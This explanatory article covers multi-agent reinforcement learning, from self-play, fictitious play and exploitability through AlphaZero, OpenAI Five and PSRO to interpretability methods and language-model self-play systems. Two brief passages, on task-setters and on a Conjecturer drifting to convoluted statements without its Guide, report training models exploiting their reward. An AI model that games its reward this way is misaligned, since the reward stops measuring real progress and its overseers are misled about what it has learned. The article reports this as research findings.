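# Reinforcement-learning agents trained by self-play and in populations, and how their behaviour has been explained

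## Agents, games and explanations: the terms needed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, and the best action for each depends on what the others do. Researchers often train these agents by self-play, in which an agent plays with or against current or past copies of itself, or by population methods, in which several distinct agents play one another. Self-play produced AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess and Go better than any human. A population of agents produced AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster rank in the strategy video game StarCraft II. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also cites projects from 2024 and 2025 that trained language models by self-play.

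These agents learn their strategies through training, which adjusts the weights of their neural networks. The weights are long lists of numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing about a strategy by reading them. Researchers therefore study the trained agents to find out what they have learned and how they choose their actions.

### A single learner

At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which is what it can perceive of its surroundings (such as a chess position or the pixels of a video game), and takes an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, then changes and returns a reward, a single number. The agent's policy, usually written π, is the rule that determines its actions from its observations. A policy can be deterministic, always choosing the same action in the same situation, or stochastic, giving each action a probability. Stochastic policies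 matter in games because some opponents can exploit a predictable player.

Rewards may come late. A chess program typically receives 0 for every move until the game ends, and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. What the agent tries to maximise is therefore a sum over the future, the discounted return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts for about 0.73. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if an agent starts in situation $s$ and follows policy π from there. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows π. In a chess program that scores a win as 1 and a loss as −1, with no discounting and no draws, a value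 of 0.4 means an expected win rate of 70% from that position.

An agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected return. The doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) describes the main kinds of algorithm for doing this. Value-based algorithms such as Q-learning estimate $Q$ and take the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the network's weights directly to make actions with better-than-average returns more probable. Actor-critic algorithms estimate values and adjust the policy at the same time.

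### Several learners

The usual mathematical model of a single learner is the Markov decision process. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this model can represent other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. He proposed using Markov games, an existing model from game theory. A Markov game has a set of states and, for each player, a set of actions and a reward function. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state from the current state and all players' actions. Each player's expected return, $J_i(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$, therefore depends on every player's policy, but the player controls only its own. In many games the players also observe different things, as in poker, where each sees only their own cards. A good policy then has to use the player's history of observations.

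Rock-paper-scissors is about the smallest game that shows what follows from this. It has one state and one simultaneous choice. In each cell below, the first number is the reward for the player who picks the row, and the second is for the player who picks the column.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Paper | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Scissors | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

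Suppose the column player plays rock 60% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 20%, and never changes these proportions. The row player's average payoff is then 0 for rock, 0.4 for paper and −0.4 for scissors. This is an ordinary single-agent problem, because the column player can be treated as a fixed part of the environment. A learner that tries each action often enough will settle on paper.

The same holds in any Markov game. Murphy writes the world as player $i$ meets it like this:

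$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

$T$ is the transition rule of the game itself, and $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other players. Averaging $T$ over those actions, weighted by their probabilities under the other players' policies, gives $T_i$, the chance of each next state given player $i$'s own action. Single-agent methods apply unchanged as long as the policies $\pi_j$ stay fixed, because $T_i$ then stays fixed too. When the other players are learning, $T_i$ changes during training although the game's rules do not, and researchers call the problem non-stationary. In the example, a column player who notices the row player choosing paper so often will switch to scissors, making paper the row player's worst action.

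This removes the learner's guarantees. Q-learning, for instance, provably finds the optimal values in a finite problem with bounded rewards if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and shrinks its learning steps at a suitable rate. But the theorem, which Ding states in the thesis, assumes one fixed transition rule and one fixed reward function. An agent can still treat its fellow learners as part of the environment and run a single-agent algorithm, although the theorem no longer covers that case.

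### Kinds of game

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game because the rewards in every cell add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Chess, Go and one-against-one StarCraft II are also zero-sum. In a fully cooperative game, all players receive the same reward, so they have no conflict of interest, but they must still coordinate. Learning is also harder because of the multi-agent credit assignment problem, which is that players cannot tell from a shared reward whose action produced it.

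Everything in between is a mixed-motive game, which game theorists usually call general-sum. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two suspects in separate cells each decide whether to stay silent or to talk and implicate the other. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both talk, each serves three. If only one talks, that one goes free and the other serves five. Talking shortens a suspect's own sentence whatever the other does, but both serve longer if both talk than if both stay silent.

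### Best response, Nash equilibrium, exploitability

A best response is a policy with the highest expected return against a fixed set of policies for the other players. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, the best response is to play paper every time. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

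Exploitability is a measure of how far two players in a zero-sum game are from equilibrium. Let $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be the expected reward of player 1, which is also the expected loss of player 2. Murphy defines

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\mathrm{BR}(\pi_2), \pi_2) - J(\pi_1, \mathrm{BR}(\pi_1))\right]$$

Here $\mathrm{BR}(\pi)$ is the other player's best response to the policy $\pi$. The first term is what player 1 could earn by switching to a best response while player 2 keeps its policy. The second is the lowest reward player 2 could hold player 1 to by switching while player 1 keeps its policy. If both players always play rock, either could win every round by switching to paper, so the first term is 1 and the second is −1. The exploitability is ½ × (1 − (−1)) = 1, the highest possible in this game. If both play the uniform mixture, choosing each action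 with probability 1/3, every action earns 0 on average against the opponent, so both terms and the exploitability are 0.

The uniform mixture is the only equilibrium policy. If a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, an opponent earns on average $s-p$ with rock, $r-s$ with paper and $p-r$ with scissors. These amounts sum to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and the opponent can gain by playing that move. All three are zero only when $r = p = s = 1/3$. The 60-20-20 habit has an exploitability of 0.4.

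Published figures may not be directly comparable because definitions differ. Ding uses the same gap without the factor of one half, which would give "always rock" a score of 2.

A policy with low exploitability is safe, but it may not take full advantage of a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform mixture earns 0 on average against somebody who always plays rock, while paper would earn 1 in every round. A player who follows an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game can ignore who the opponent is, because no opponent can push the player's expected reward below the level the equilibrium secures.

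Nobody can compute an exact best response for a game the size of Go or StarCraft II, so researchers freeze the policy they want to test and train a new agent to beat it. The new agent's winnings are a lower bound on what an opponent could win against that policy, because a better-trained opponent might win more. Ding tests policies for two-player Atari video games this way, and complains that much of the field's well-known work measured success by results against fixed programs, average human players, or experts over a handful of games. An agent can do well in such matches and still have a serious weakness that no opponent looked for.

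Outside two-player zero-sum games, there is less reason to play an equilibrium policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both prisoners to talk, and each then serves three years, although each would serve only one if both stayed silent. Other games have several equilibria. Murphy gives the example of a couple who would rather spend the evening together than apart, but disagree about whether to go to the opera or a football match. Both going to the opera is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the football. If one follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, they both get nothing, even though each has followed an equilibrium policy.

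### What an explanation can be about

These policies are neural networks, which consist of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers that the layers compute for a given input are the network's activations. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input, so researchers look in the activations for information about the current position. They seldom find it in a single number, because one unit (the part of a layer that computes one activation) often responds to several things that people would see as unrelated, and information about one thing may be spread over many units.

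There is no agreed way to classify explanations of such agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain: a whole policy, a particular sequence of events, or one action in one situation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which covers neural networks in general, sorts methods by the kind of evidence they yield. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) separates questions about one agent from questions about several agents and about training. Together, these schemes suggest five things that an explanation of a game-playing agent can be about.

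When a chess program declines to capture a free pawn, one can ask which inputs, here pieces and squares, the decision depended on. Methods for answering this are quick and widely used, but they show only where the relevant information is, not what the network did with it. Barez and colleagues warn that different methods can give quite different answers for the same decision, and that some give much the same answer even when the network's parameters change.

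An explanation can also identify which concepts the network represents. A concept is a property of a situation that people can name or learn, such as king safety. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any reusable unit of information, including ones people have no description for. It is harder to explain what computation the network performed, for example whether it worked out the opponent's reply before rejecting a capture. Explanations of this kind support the strongest claims, but they take the most work and usually cover only part of what the network does.

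Other explanations concern behaviour over time. They may cover a single game, as when a sacrifice makes sense only as part of a twenty-move plan, or the course of training, as when an agent drops one style of play for another. When several agents act together, an explanation can describe one agent's role, such as how much it contributed to a shared win. Explanations of this last kind are scarce, and in early 2025 Poupart and colleagues described interpretability in multi-agent deep reinforcement learning as "anecdotal".

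Most of this work uses post-hoc explanations, which researchers make from an already trained agent without changing how it was built. The alternative is to build an agent whose policy people can read directly, such as a short decision tree. Poupart and colleagues argue for post-hoc methods, saying that readable designs scale badly to complex tasks and to many interacting agents. They concede that nobody has a list of correct explanations to check the post-hoc ones against.

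### Information present and information used

Probes and interventions come up often. A probe is a small model trained to predict a concept from a network's activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to something inside the network, usually its activations, made to see whether the output changes.

If a probe can predict from a chess network's activations whether the king is in danger, those activations contain information about king safety, but the network may not use it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, with nothing later in the network depending on it, or the probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with king danger, such as the number of pieces left on the board.

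Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested how much this matters in practice, using the language model BERT. They removed a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. In its simplest form the removal is a projection. If the probe has found that a property lies along a direction $w$ in the space of activations, one replaces the activations $h$ by

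$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

which leaves nothing along $w$ for a later layer to read. How well a probe could detect a property turned out not to correlate with how much the model needed it. That is an awkward result for anyone who would like to read importance off a probe's accuracy.

Interventions can mislead in the opposite direction, by making information seem unused when the network does use it. If the output stays the same after a removal, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, or reach the same answer by another path. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) describes a related case in language models that infer a task from a few worked examples in their input. Probes identified the task from the activations with 100% accuracy, yet transplanting the activations at any single position in the text carried the task over 0%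 of the time. The transfer worked when the researchers intervened at nearly all the positions together, so the model was using information spread across the whole input.

Evidence is most convincing when an intervention produces a specific change that the researchers predicted. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a network that receives only the list of moves in a board game and predicts the next move. A probe can recover the board position from the network's activations. Researchers can then edit this internal representation of the board while leaving the list of moves unchanged. If the predicted moves shift to ones that would be legal on the edited board, the network's predictions depend on that representation.

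## Self-play: learning against copies of oneself

An agent that trains against a fixed opponent has nothing more to learn once it has found a best response. In self-play, the opponent improves whenever the agent does, so the agent keeps facing an opponent of about its own strength. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) traces the method back to Arthur Samuel's work on checkers and to TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon to expert level and surpassed its author's earlier program, which had been trained on expert data.

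### The basic loop

Hernandez and colleagues describe self-play as a wrapper around an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm:

1. Start a pool that contains only a copy of the agent's current policy.
2. Draw policies from the pool to control the other players, and keep them fixed during the game.
3. Play the game.
4. Update the agent's policy from what happened.
5. Decide whether to add a copy of the updated policy to the pool and whether to discard older copies, then return to step 2.

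Versions of self-play differ mainly in how they draw opponents and which copies they keep. The simplest version, which Hernandez and colleagues call naive self-play, keeps only the latest copy.

In a zero-sum game the two copies' rewards add up to zero, so an algorithm that tried to increase the total would learn nothing. Each update therefore treats one player as the learner and the other as part of the environment. The policy must also be able to play either side. AlphaZero's input shows the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, which lets one network play both White and Black. In games where the players have entirely different roles, a copy of the agent may be unable to play the opponent's role.

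### Cycling and fictitious play

A naive self-play agent that finds an exact best response to its latest copy in every round can cycle forever in rock-paper-scissors. If it starts with "always rock", it moves to "always paper", then "always scissors", then back to "always rock". Every policy in this cycle has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible, but a chart of win rates against the previous version would look like steady progress because each policy beats its predecessor in every game.

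This can happen because the game is non-transitive, meaning that policy A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that the solution of such a game is often a mixture of strategies. In practice, learners take small steps rather than jumping to exact best responses, but they can still go in circles. Hernandez and colleagues trained agents with several versions of self-play in a simple environment and found cycles in how the policies evolved.

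In fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, the agent responds to the average of all past opponents instead of only the latest. Suppose the agent has so far played rock $R$ times, paper $P$ times and scissors $S$ times. Against that mixture, rock earns $S-P$ in total, paper earns $R-S$ and scissors earns $P-R$. The agent next plays whichever move earns the most, and if two moves tie, it picks the one it did not just play.

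Starting with a single rock, the agent plays paper twice, scissors three times and rock three times. From then on it keeps to the order paper, scissors, rock, playing each move three times in a row. The mixture develops like this:

| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best response earns, per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 9 | 44.4% | 22.2% | 33.3% | 0.11 |
| 90 | 34.4% | 32.2% | 33.3% | 0.011 |
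| 900 | 33.4% | 33.2% | 33.3% | 0.0011 |

The average approaches the equilibrium of one third each. With this rule for ties, the most an opponent can earn against the average after $n$ rounds is exactly $1/n$. Other rules can slow the convergence but not prevent it.

However, the individual moves never settle. The agent's latest policy is always a single predictable move, and only the average over its past policies is safe. This is a problem for neural networks, because averaging two networks' weights does not average their policies. One could store every past network and pick one at random before each game, but this means storing and running thousands of copies when the network is large and the training run is long.

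### Guarantees for two-player zero-sum games

In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that the averages in fictitious play converge to equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that they can fail to converge in other games, using a two-player game with three actions per player in which the averages cycle forever. Fictitious play converges in some other classes of game, including those where all players receive the same reward, but it may converge to a poor equilibrium.

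Equilibrium policies are also interchangeable in two-player zero-sum games. Suppose one self-play run finds the equilibrium $(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ and another finds $(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$. As before, $J$ is player 1's expected reward, which player 2 tries to minimise. Because $\pi_2$ is a best response to $\pi_1$, and $\sigma_1$ is a best response to $\sigma_2$,

$$J(\pi_1, \pi_2) \le J(\pi_1, \sigma_2) \le J(\sigma_1, \sigma_2).$$

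The same argument with the two runs swapped gives $J(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \le J(\sigma_1, \pi_2) \le J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, so all four numbers are equal. If player 1 from the first run plays player 2 from the second, neither does worse than against its own training partner.

This fails for the couple choosing between the opera and the football match, who can end up apart if each follows a policy from a different equilibrium. Even in a zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is not guaranteed to be safe when there are three or more players, because two opponents may be able to hurt the third player by changing their policies together.

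Deep reinforcement learning does not meet the conditions of Robinson's theorem even in two-player zero-sum games. The theorem assumes an exact best response to an exact average, and a neural network trained on a finite number of games provides neither. The evidence that self-play works in Go or Dota 2 is therefore experimental.

### Pools of past opponents

Most large systems approximate fictitious play by training against a sample of past copies. Without these copies, an agent tends to forget how to beat older strategies, because training adjusts its network's weights to do well in recent games. If the current opponent never attacks early, for example, the agent may lose its defence against early attacks, and an old strategy that uses them can beat it again.

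How far back opponents are sampled affects how well an agent performs. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) describes a test with simulated sumo wrestlers. If the opponent's latest version is number $v$, the training program draws a version uniformly between $\delta v$ and $v$. With $\delta = 1$ the agent always meets the latest version, and with $\delta = 0$ it may meet any version since the start. The researchers trained agents with $\delta$ set to 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0 and had them wrestle one another. The agents trained only against the latest version did worst.

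Very old copies can also be poor opponents. A humanoid that moves at random falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns little, although a four-legged "ant" that moves at random is still a reasonable opponent in a small arena.

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2, trained against a self-adjusting pool of opponents. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the agent played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. They wanted to avoid what they call "strategy collapse", in which an agent learns to beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to handle other opponents.

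Each past version $i$ had a quality score $q_i$, and the program chose it with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. If the current agent lost to that version, the score stayed the same. If the current agent won, the score fell:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of past versions and η is 0.01. Dividing by $p_i$ corrects for how often a version plays. If the program chooses a version half as often, its score drops twice as much per defeat, so on average the score depends on how beatable the version is. The program gradually stopped choosing opponents that the agent always beat, and kept choosing those that could still beat it. Every ten iterations, it added the current agent to the pool with a score equal to the highest in the pool.

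Berner and colleagues compare this to fictitious play, but note that they used the latest policy rather than an average. Robinson's theorem does not cover the latest policy, even when the opponents are a perfect sample of past policies.

### AlphaZero: learning from search

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which always trained against its latest network. AlphaZero combined self-play with tree search, looking through possible future moves before acting.

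First, the network receives a position and outputs a list of move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a number $v$, which estimates the final result, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. At the start of training its weights are random, so both outputs are useless.

Next, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search from that position. During training, each search consists of 800 simulations. A simulation follows a line of moves through the tree of positions already examined, favouring moves that have a high probability under $\mathbf{p}$, have led to positions with high values, and have received few visits so far. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result counts towards the average value of every move on the way there. After all the simulations, the share of visits that each move received forms a new list of probabilities, π. (In this method π stands for the search's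 output, not for the agent's policy in general.)

The visit shares are usually a better guide than $\mathbf{p}$, because the search has examined what happens after each move. A capture may look attractive at first, but the search visits it less often after finding a strong reply. The program draws its move at random according to π. It adds random noise to $\mathbf{p}$ at the start of each search, so that the search still tries moves to which the network gives a low probability.

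Both sides play this way until the game ends with a result $z$, scored as 1, 0 or −1 from the viewpoint of the player to move. The training program then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search. The third penalises large weights, and $c$ sets the strength of that penalty.

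Suppose a position has three legal moves, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the network estimates the position's value at 0.2. The search makes 800 visits, of which 200, 520 and 80 go to the three moves, so π is 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10. The player to move goes on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is about 1.12, using natural logarithms, and would fall to its minimum of about 0.86 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. Training therefore raises the value estimate and shifts probability to the second move. The next search starts from better estimates and can use more of its simulations on promising lines, which produces a better training target.

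AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and no human games. In chess it played 44 million training games over 700,000 training steps, which took nine hours on thousands of specialised processors. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million.

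AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, generated training games with its best network so far, and replaced that network only when a new one won more than 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the newest weights.

Silver and colleagues do not report a problem with cycling. Search probably helps, because the program can work out an answer to a forgotten attack during the game. Chess and Go players can also see the whole position, so neither side needs to be unpredictable, as it would in rock-paper-scissors. These are plausible reasons, not guarantees, and researchers later found ways to beat very strong Go programs that had learned by self-play.

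### OpenAI Five: learning without search

Tree search suits games with fairly few possible moves and no hidden information. In Dota 2, two teams of five compete, with each player controlling one character, and each team sees only the part of the map near its own units. A game lasts about 20,000 time steps, with 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions at a typical step. OpenAI Five played Dota 2 without tree search. At each step, its network assigned probabilities to actions based on what it had observed so far, and the program drew an action at random according to those probabilities.

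One network controlled all five heroes through separate copies, each with its own memory and an input that identified its hero. The agent therefore played alongside copies of itself as well as against them. It was rewarded for winning and for other things, such as collecting resources, and Berner and colleagues subtracted the other team's reward to keep the game zero-sum.

AlphaZero learned from the results of finished games, but a training game of Dota 2 could take two hours. At first, the machines playing the games sent their data only when a game ended, by which time the network had gone through thousands of updates. Training on such old data was often useless or harmful. In the final system, the machines sent data every 256 time steps, or about 34 seconds of play, and the network trained on slices of 16 steps, or about two seconds.

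The network could still learn long plans from short slices because it also estimated the value of each situation. If an action led to a situation with a higher estimated value than expected, the action became more probable, even if its full benefits were minutes away. The researchers also took a skilled agent that looked about three minutes ahead and continued its training with a discount factor that made it look further. This improved the agent, up to the longest span they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes.

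OpenAI Five trained for ten months and beat the Dota 2 world champions, Team OG, 2–0 in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, though human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. It played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written rules determined which items it bought.

Its final policy could still be beaten. The researchers trained a second agent from scratch with the finished code, using about a fifth of the computing power, and it won more than 98% of its games against the version that had beaten the champions. In the public games, 29 human teams also beat the first agent at least once.

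### Language models that play games

In work on language models from 2025 and 2026, "self-play" can mean that copies of a model play a game against each other, with the rules determining who wins. It can also mean that a model sets tasks and then learns by solving them.

Game-playing of the first kind is close to what AlphaZero did, but it is usually meant to improve reasoning in general. SPIRAL, an early example, used three hand-written games: tic-tac-toe, a very small form of poker and a negotiation game. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to supply many more games in *GAMESMITH*.

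In GameSmith, one language model writes the rules of a new two-player zero-sum game and another programs it. The code that assigns rewards and hides private information is fixed in advance, so a badly written game cannot corrupt it. A third model, from a different family, then programs the same rules without seeing the first version. The system runs both programs with the same random seeds and rejects the game if their results ever differ. This produced 26 new games, which, together with SPIRAL's three, gave 336 variants when rules, size and notation were varied.

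The smaller model first learns to imitate the reasoning and moves of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, from games the larger model played against itself. The smaller model then plays against a copy of itself and learns from wins and losses.

With so many variants, the model plays each one only a few times, which makes it hard to tell good play from an easy game. Winning with the first move in a game that favours the first player says little. The training program therefore subtracts an expected result, or baseline, from each actual result. GameSmith's main innovation here is a baseline that borrows information from other games:

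$$b = \frac{K\bar{y} + \kappa m}{K + \kappa}$$

$\bar{y}$ is the average result of the $K$ other plays of the same game from the same seat in the current batch, and $m$ is a prediction from the game's rules and size, based on earlier batches. The constant κ sets the weight of the prediction. In the main experiments each game had five plays, so $K$ was 4, and κ was also 4, which gave the average and the prediction equal weight. If $\bar{y}$ is 0.5 and $m$ is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3, and a win counts as 0.7 instead of 1. Another term adjusts for how good each position in the game is.

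Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base on 13 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning. Its average score rose from 45.5 to 62.5 after imitation and to 64.9 after self-play. The average was 60.6 after imitating the larger model on SPIRAL's three games, and 60.8 after imitating it on reasoning problems that were not games.

So most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model. Self-play added 2.4 points for this model and 0.3 to 2.8 points for three others. With SPIRAL's way of calculating the baseline, self-play on the new games added only 0.2 points to Qwen3-4B-Base and slightly lowered the scores of two of the other models. For Mistral-Nemo, imitation on ordinary reasoning problems worked better than imitation on games, by 5.8 points.

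### Language models that set their own tasks

The second meaning of self-play has become common. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) gives Absolute Zero, in which one model both proposes tasks and solves them, as the clearest example. Another system in the survey alternates between adding bugs to software and fixing them.

Designers reward the task-setter for tasks of medium difficulty, because a setter rewarded whenever the solver failed would learn to set impossible tasks. This means the two roles are not playing a zero-sum game, so the guarantees for two-player zero-sum games do not apply, and the setter can learn to produce tasks that earn a high reward but teach the solver nothing.

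Systems also differ in how they check answers. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) contrasts Absolute Zero, which runs code to check them, with R-Zero, which relies on the solver's uncertainty. According to *SPADE* (2026), R-Zero trains two separate copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them.

The Solver answers each question several times, and $s$ is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. The Challenger's reward is the smaller of $s$ and $1-s$, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Before the penalty, the reward is highest, at 0.5, when five of ten answers agree, and falls to 0.1 when nine agree. The Solver then trains towards the most common answer, which may be wrong.

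R-Zero improves for a few rounds and then gets worse. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tracked it for five rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks peaked at 49.1 and fell to 42.9 by the fifth round, close to the untrained model's 42.6. The paper attributes the decline to a "diversity illusion", in which the questions look varied but exercise the same few skills.

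One cause is that R-Zero penalises repetition only within a batch, so the Challenger can return to questions from earlier rounds. This resembles the cycling in rock-paper-scissors. The share of new questions that another language model judged equivalent to earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%. The other cause is that R-Zero compares wording, but differently worded questions, such as one about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels, may need the same calculation.

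R-Diverse addresses the first cause with a memory of past questions, which serves roughly the same purpose as an opponent pool. The Challenger loses reward for questions close to those in memory, and old questions make up 30% of the Solver's training set. To detect questions that differ only in wording, the system has a model translate each question into a short program that would solve it, and compares the programs.

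The score then rose throughout the five rounds to 52.6, and the share of new questions that counted as repeats fell from 59% to 53%. The final score was 49.6 without the memory and its penalties, and 50.5 without the comparison of programs. Five rounds is a short test of whether improvement can last.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran a much longer test, about 200 rounds, on 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A proof that passes this check is certain to be correct, unlike a majority answer in R-Zero. In their method, self-guided self-play, copies of a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in Lean take three roles. For each statement not yet proved, the Conjecturer writes a simpler, related one. The Solver attempts both statements eight times. The Guide, which does not change during training,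 scores the new statement for relevance and clarity.

The Conjecturer's reward is the product of two numbers:

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

If the Solver proves a new statement in a fraction $s$ of its attempts, $R_{\text{solve}}$ is $1-s$, except that it is 0 if the Solver never succeeds or if the statement is among the easiest 30% in the batch. $R_{\text{solve}}$ is multiplied by the Guide's score, so suitable difficulty cannot make up for irrelevance. For example, a statement that the Solver proves in two of eight attempts can earn 0.75, but only if the Guide gives it full marks.

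When the researchers removed the Guide, the Conjecturer gradually shifted towards long, convoluted statements. Over 80% ended up with conclusions of the form "this or that or that", compared with less than 10% of the original problems. The Solver had more provable statements to train on, but made less progress on the original problems. When the researchers also stopped showing the Conjecturer the unsolved problems, the method did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

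The full method's estimated long-run solve rate was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers made this estimate by extending a fitted curve beyond the end of training. Estimated the same way, the rate was 67.1% for the full method and 65.5% for the version without the Guide. This gap is small, given that the fitted limit varied by 1.1% when the researchers left out some of the data.

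The trained model also solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts at each. That comparison favours the small model because it had trained on these problems, making about 1,600 attempts at each over 200 rounds. A more telling result is that self-guided self-play solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, although it also made about twice as many attempts.

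The Solver can also stall the process. When it was trained with a different algorithm, CISPO, its answers to a given problem became nearly identical across attempts, so it solved most problems either every time or never. The Conjecturer receives a reward of 0 in both cases, so it had almost nothing to learn from, and the final solve rate was essentially the same as without self-play.

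## Populations and leagues of agents

An agent in self-play plays only against current and past copies of itself, which may all share a weakness that none of them exploits. Population methods train several distinct agents against one another, so each one faces strategies it would not have developed on its own.

The name "population-based training" has two meanings. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) use it in *Policy Space Response Oracles* for methods that keep a collection of policies and train new ones against them. It also names a 2017 method for choosing training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves a network's weights. In that method, several learners train in parallel, and the program regularly overwrites weak learners with altered copies of strong ones. The learners need not play against each other, or play a game at all.

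### Policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is an algorithm that treats each trained policy as a single option, like a move in rock-paper-scissors. The players' choice is which policy to send into the match. While there are only a few policies, standard methods from game theory can solve this small game, and reinforcement learning supplies new policies to add to it. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced PSRO, which extends an earlier algorithm called double oracle. It works like this:

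1. Give each player a pool containing one policy, for instance one that acts at random.
2. Play every combination of the players' policies against each other, and record the average rewards in a payoff table.
3. Solve the table for a mixture of policies, usually a Nash equilibrium of the small game.
4. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture.
5. If a new policy earns more than the mixture does, add it to the pool and return to step 2. If none does, stop.

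The opponents stay fixed during step 4, so any single-agent algorithm can do the training. In rock-paper-scissors, where both players can share one pool, a run that starts with "always rock" takes three rounds:

| Round | Pool | Equilibrium of the payoff table | Best response | Its average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock 100% | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper 100% | Scissors | 1 |
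| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Any move | 0 |

In round 2, paper beats rock and draws with itself, so the equilibrium puts all the weight on paper. Rock stays in the pool with a weight of zero and becomes useful again in round 3 because it beats scissors. Naive self-play would have discarded rock and had to relearn it. PSRO reaches the exact equilibrium in three rounds, whereas fictitious play only approaches it.

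This example makes the method look better than it is, because the final pool contains every strategy in the game. Bighashdel and colleagues note that double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite game, but in the worst case it must add every strategy first. PSRO is useful for large games only if a small pool can represent them well.

Step 3 can also use other mixtures. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives naive self-play, and weighting all policies equally gives fictitious play. An equilibrium of a small pool may put all its weight on one policy, as in rounds 1 and 2, in which case the new policy learns to beat only that one. To prevent this, the 2017 paper gave every policy in the pool a minimum probability.

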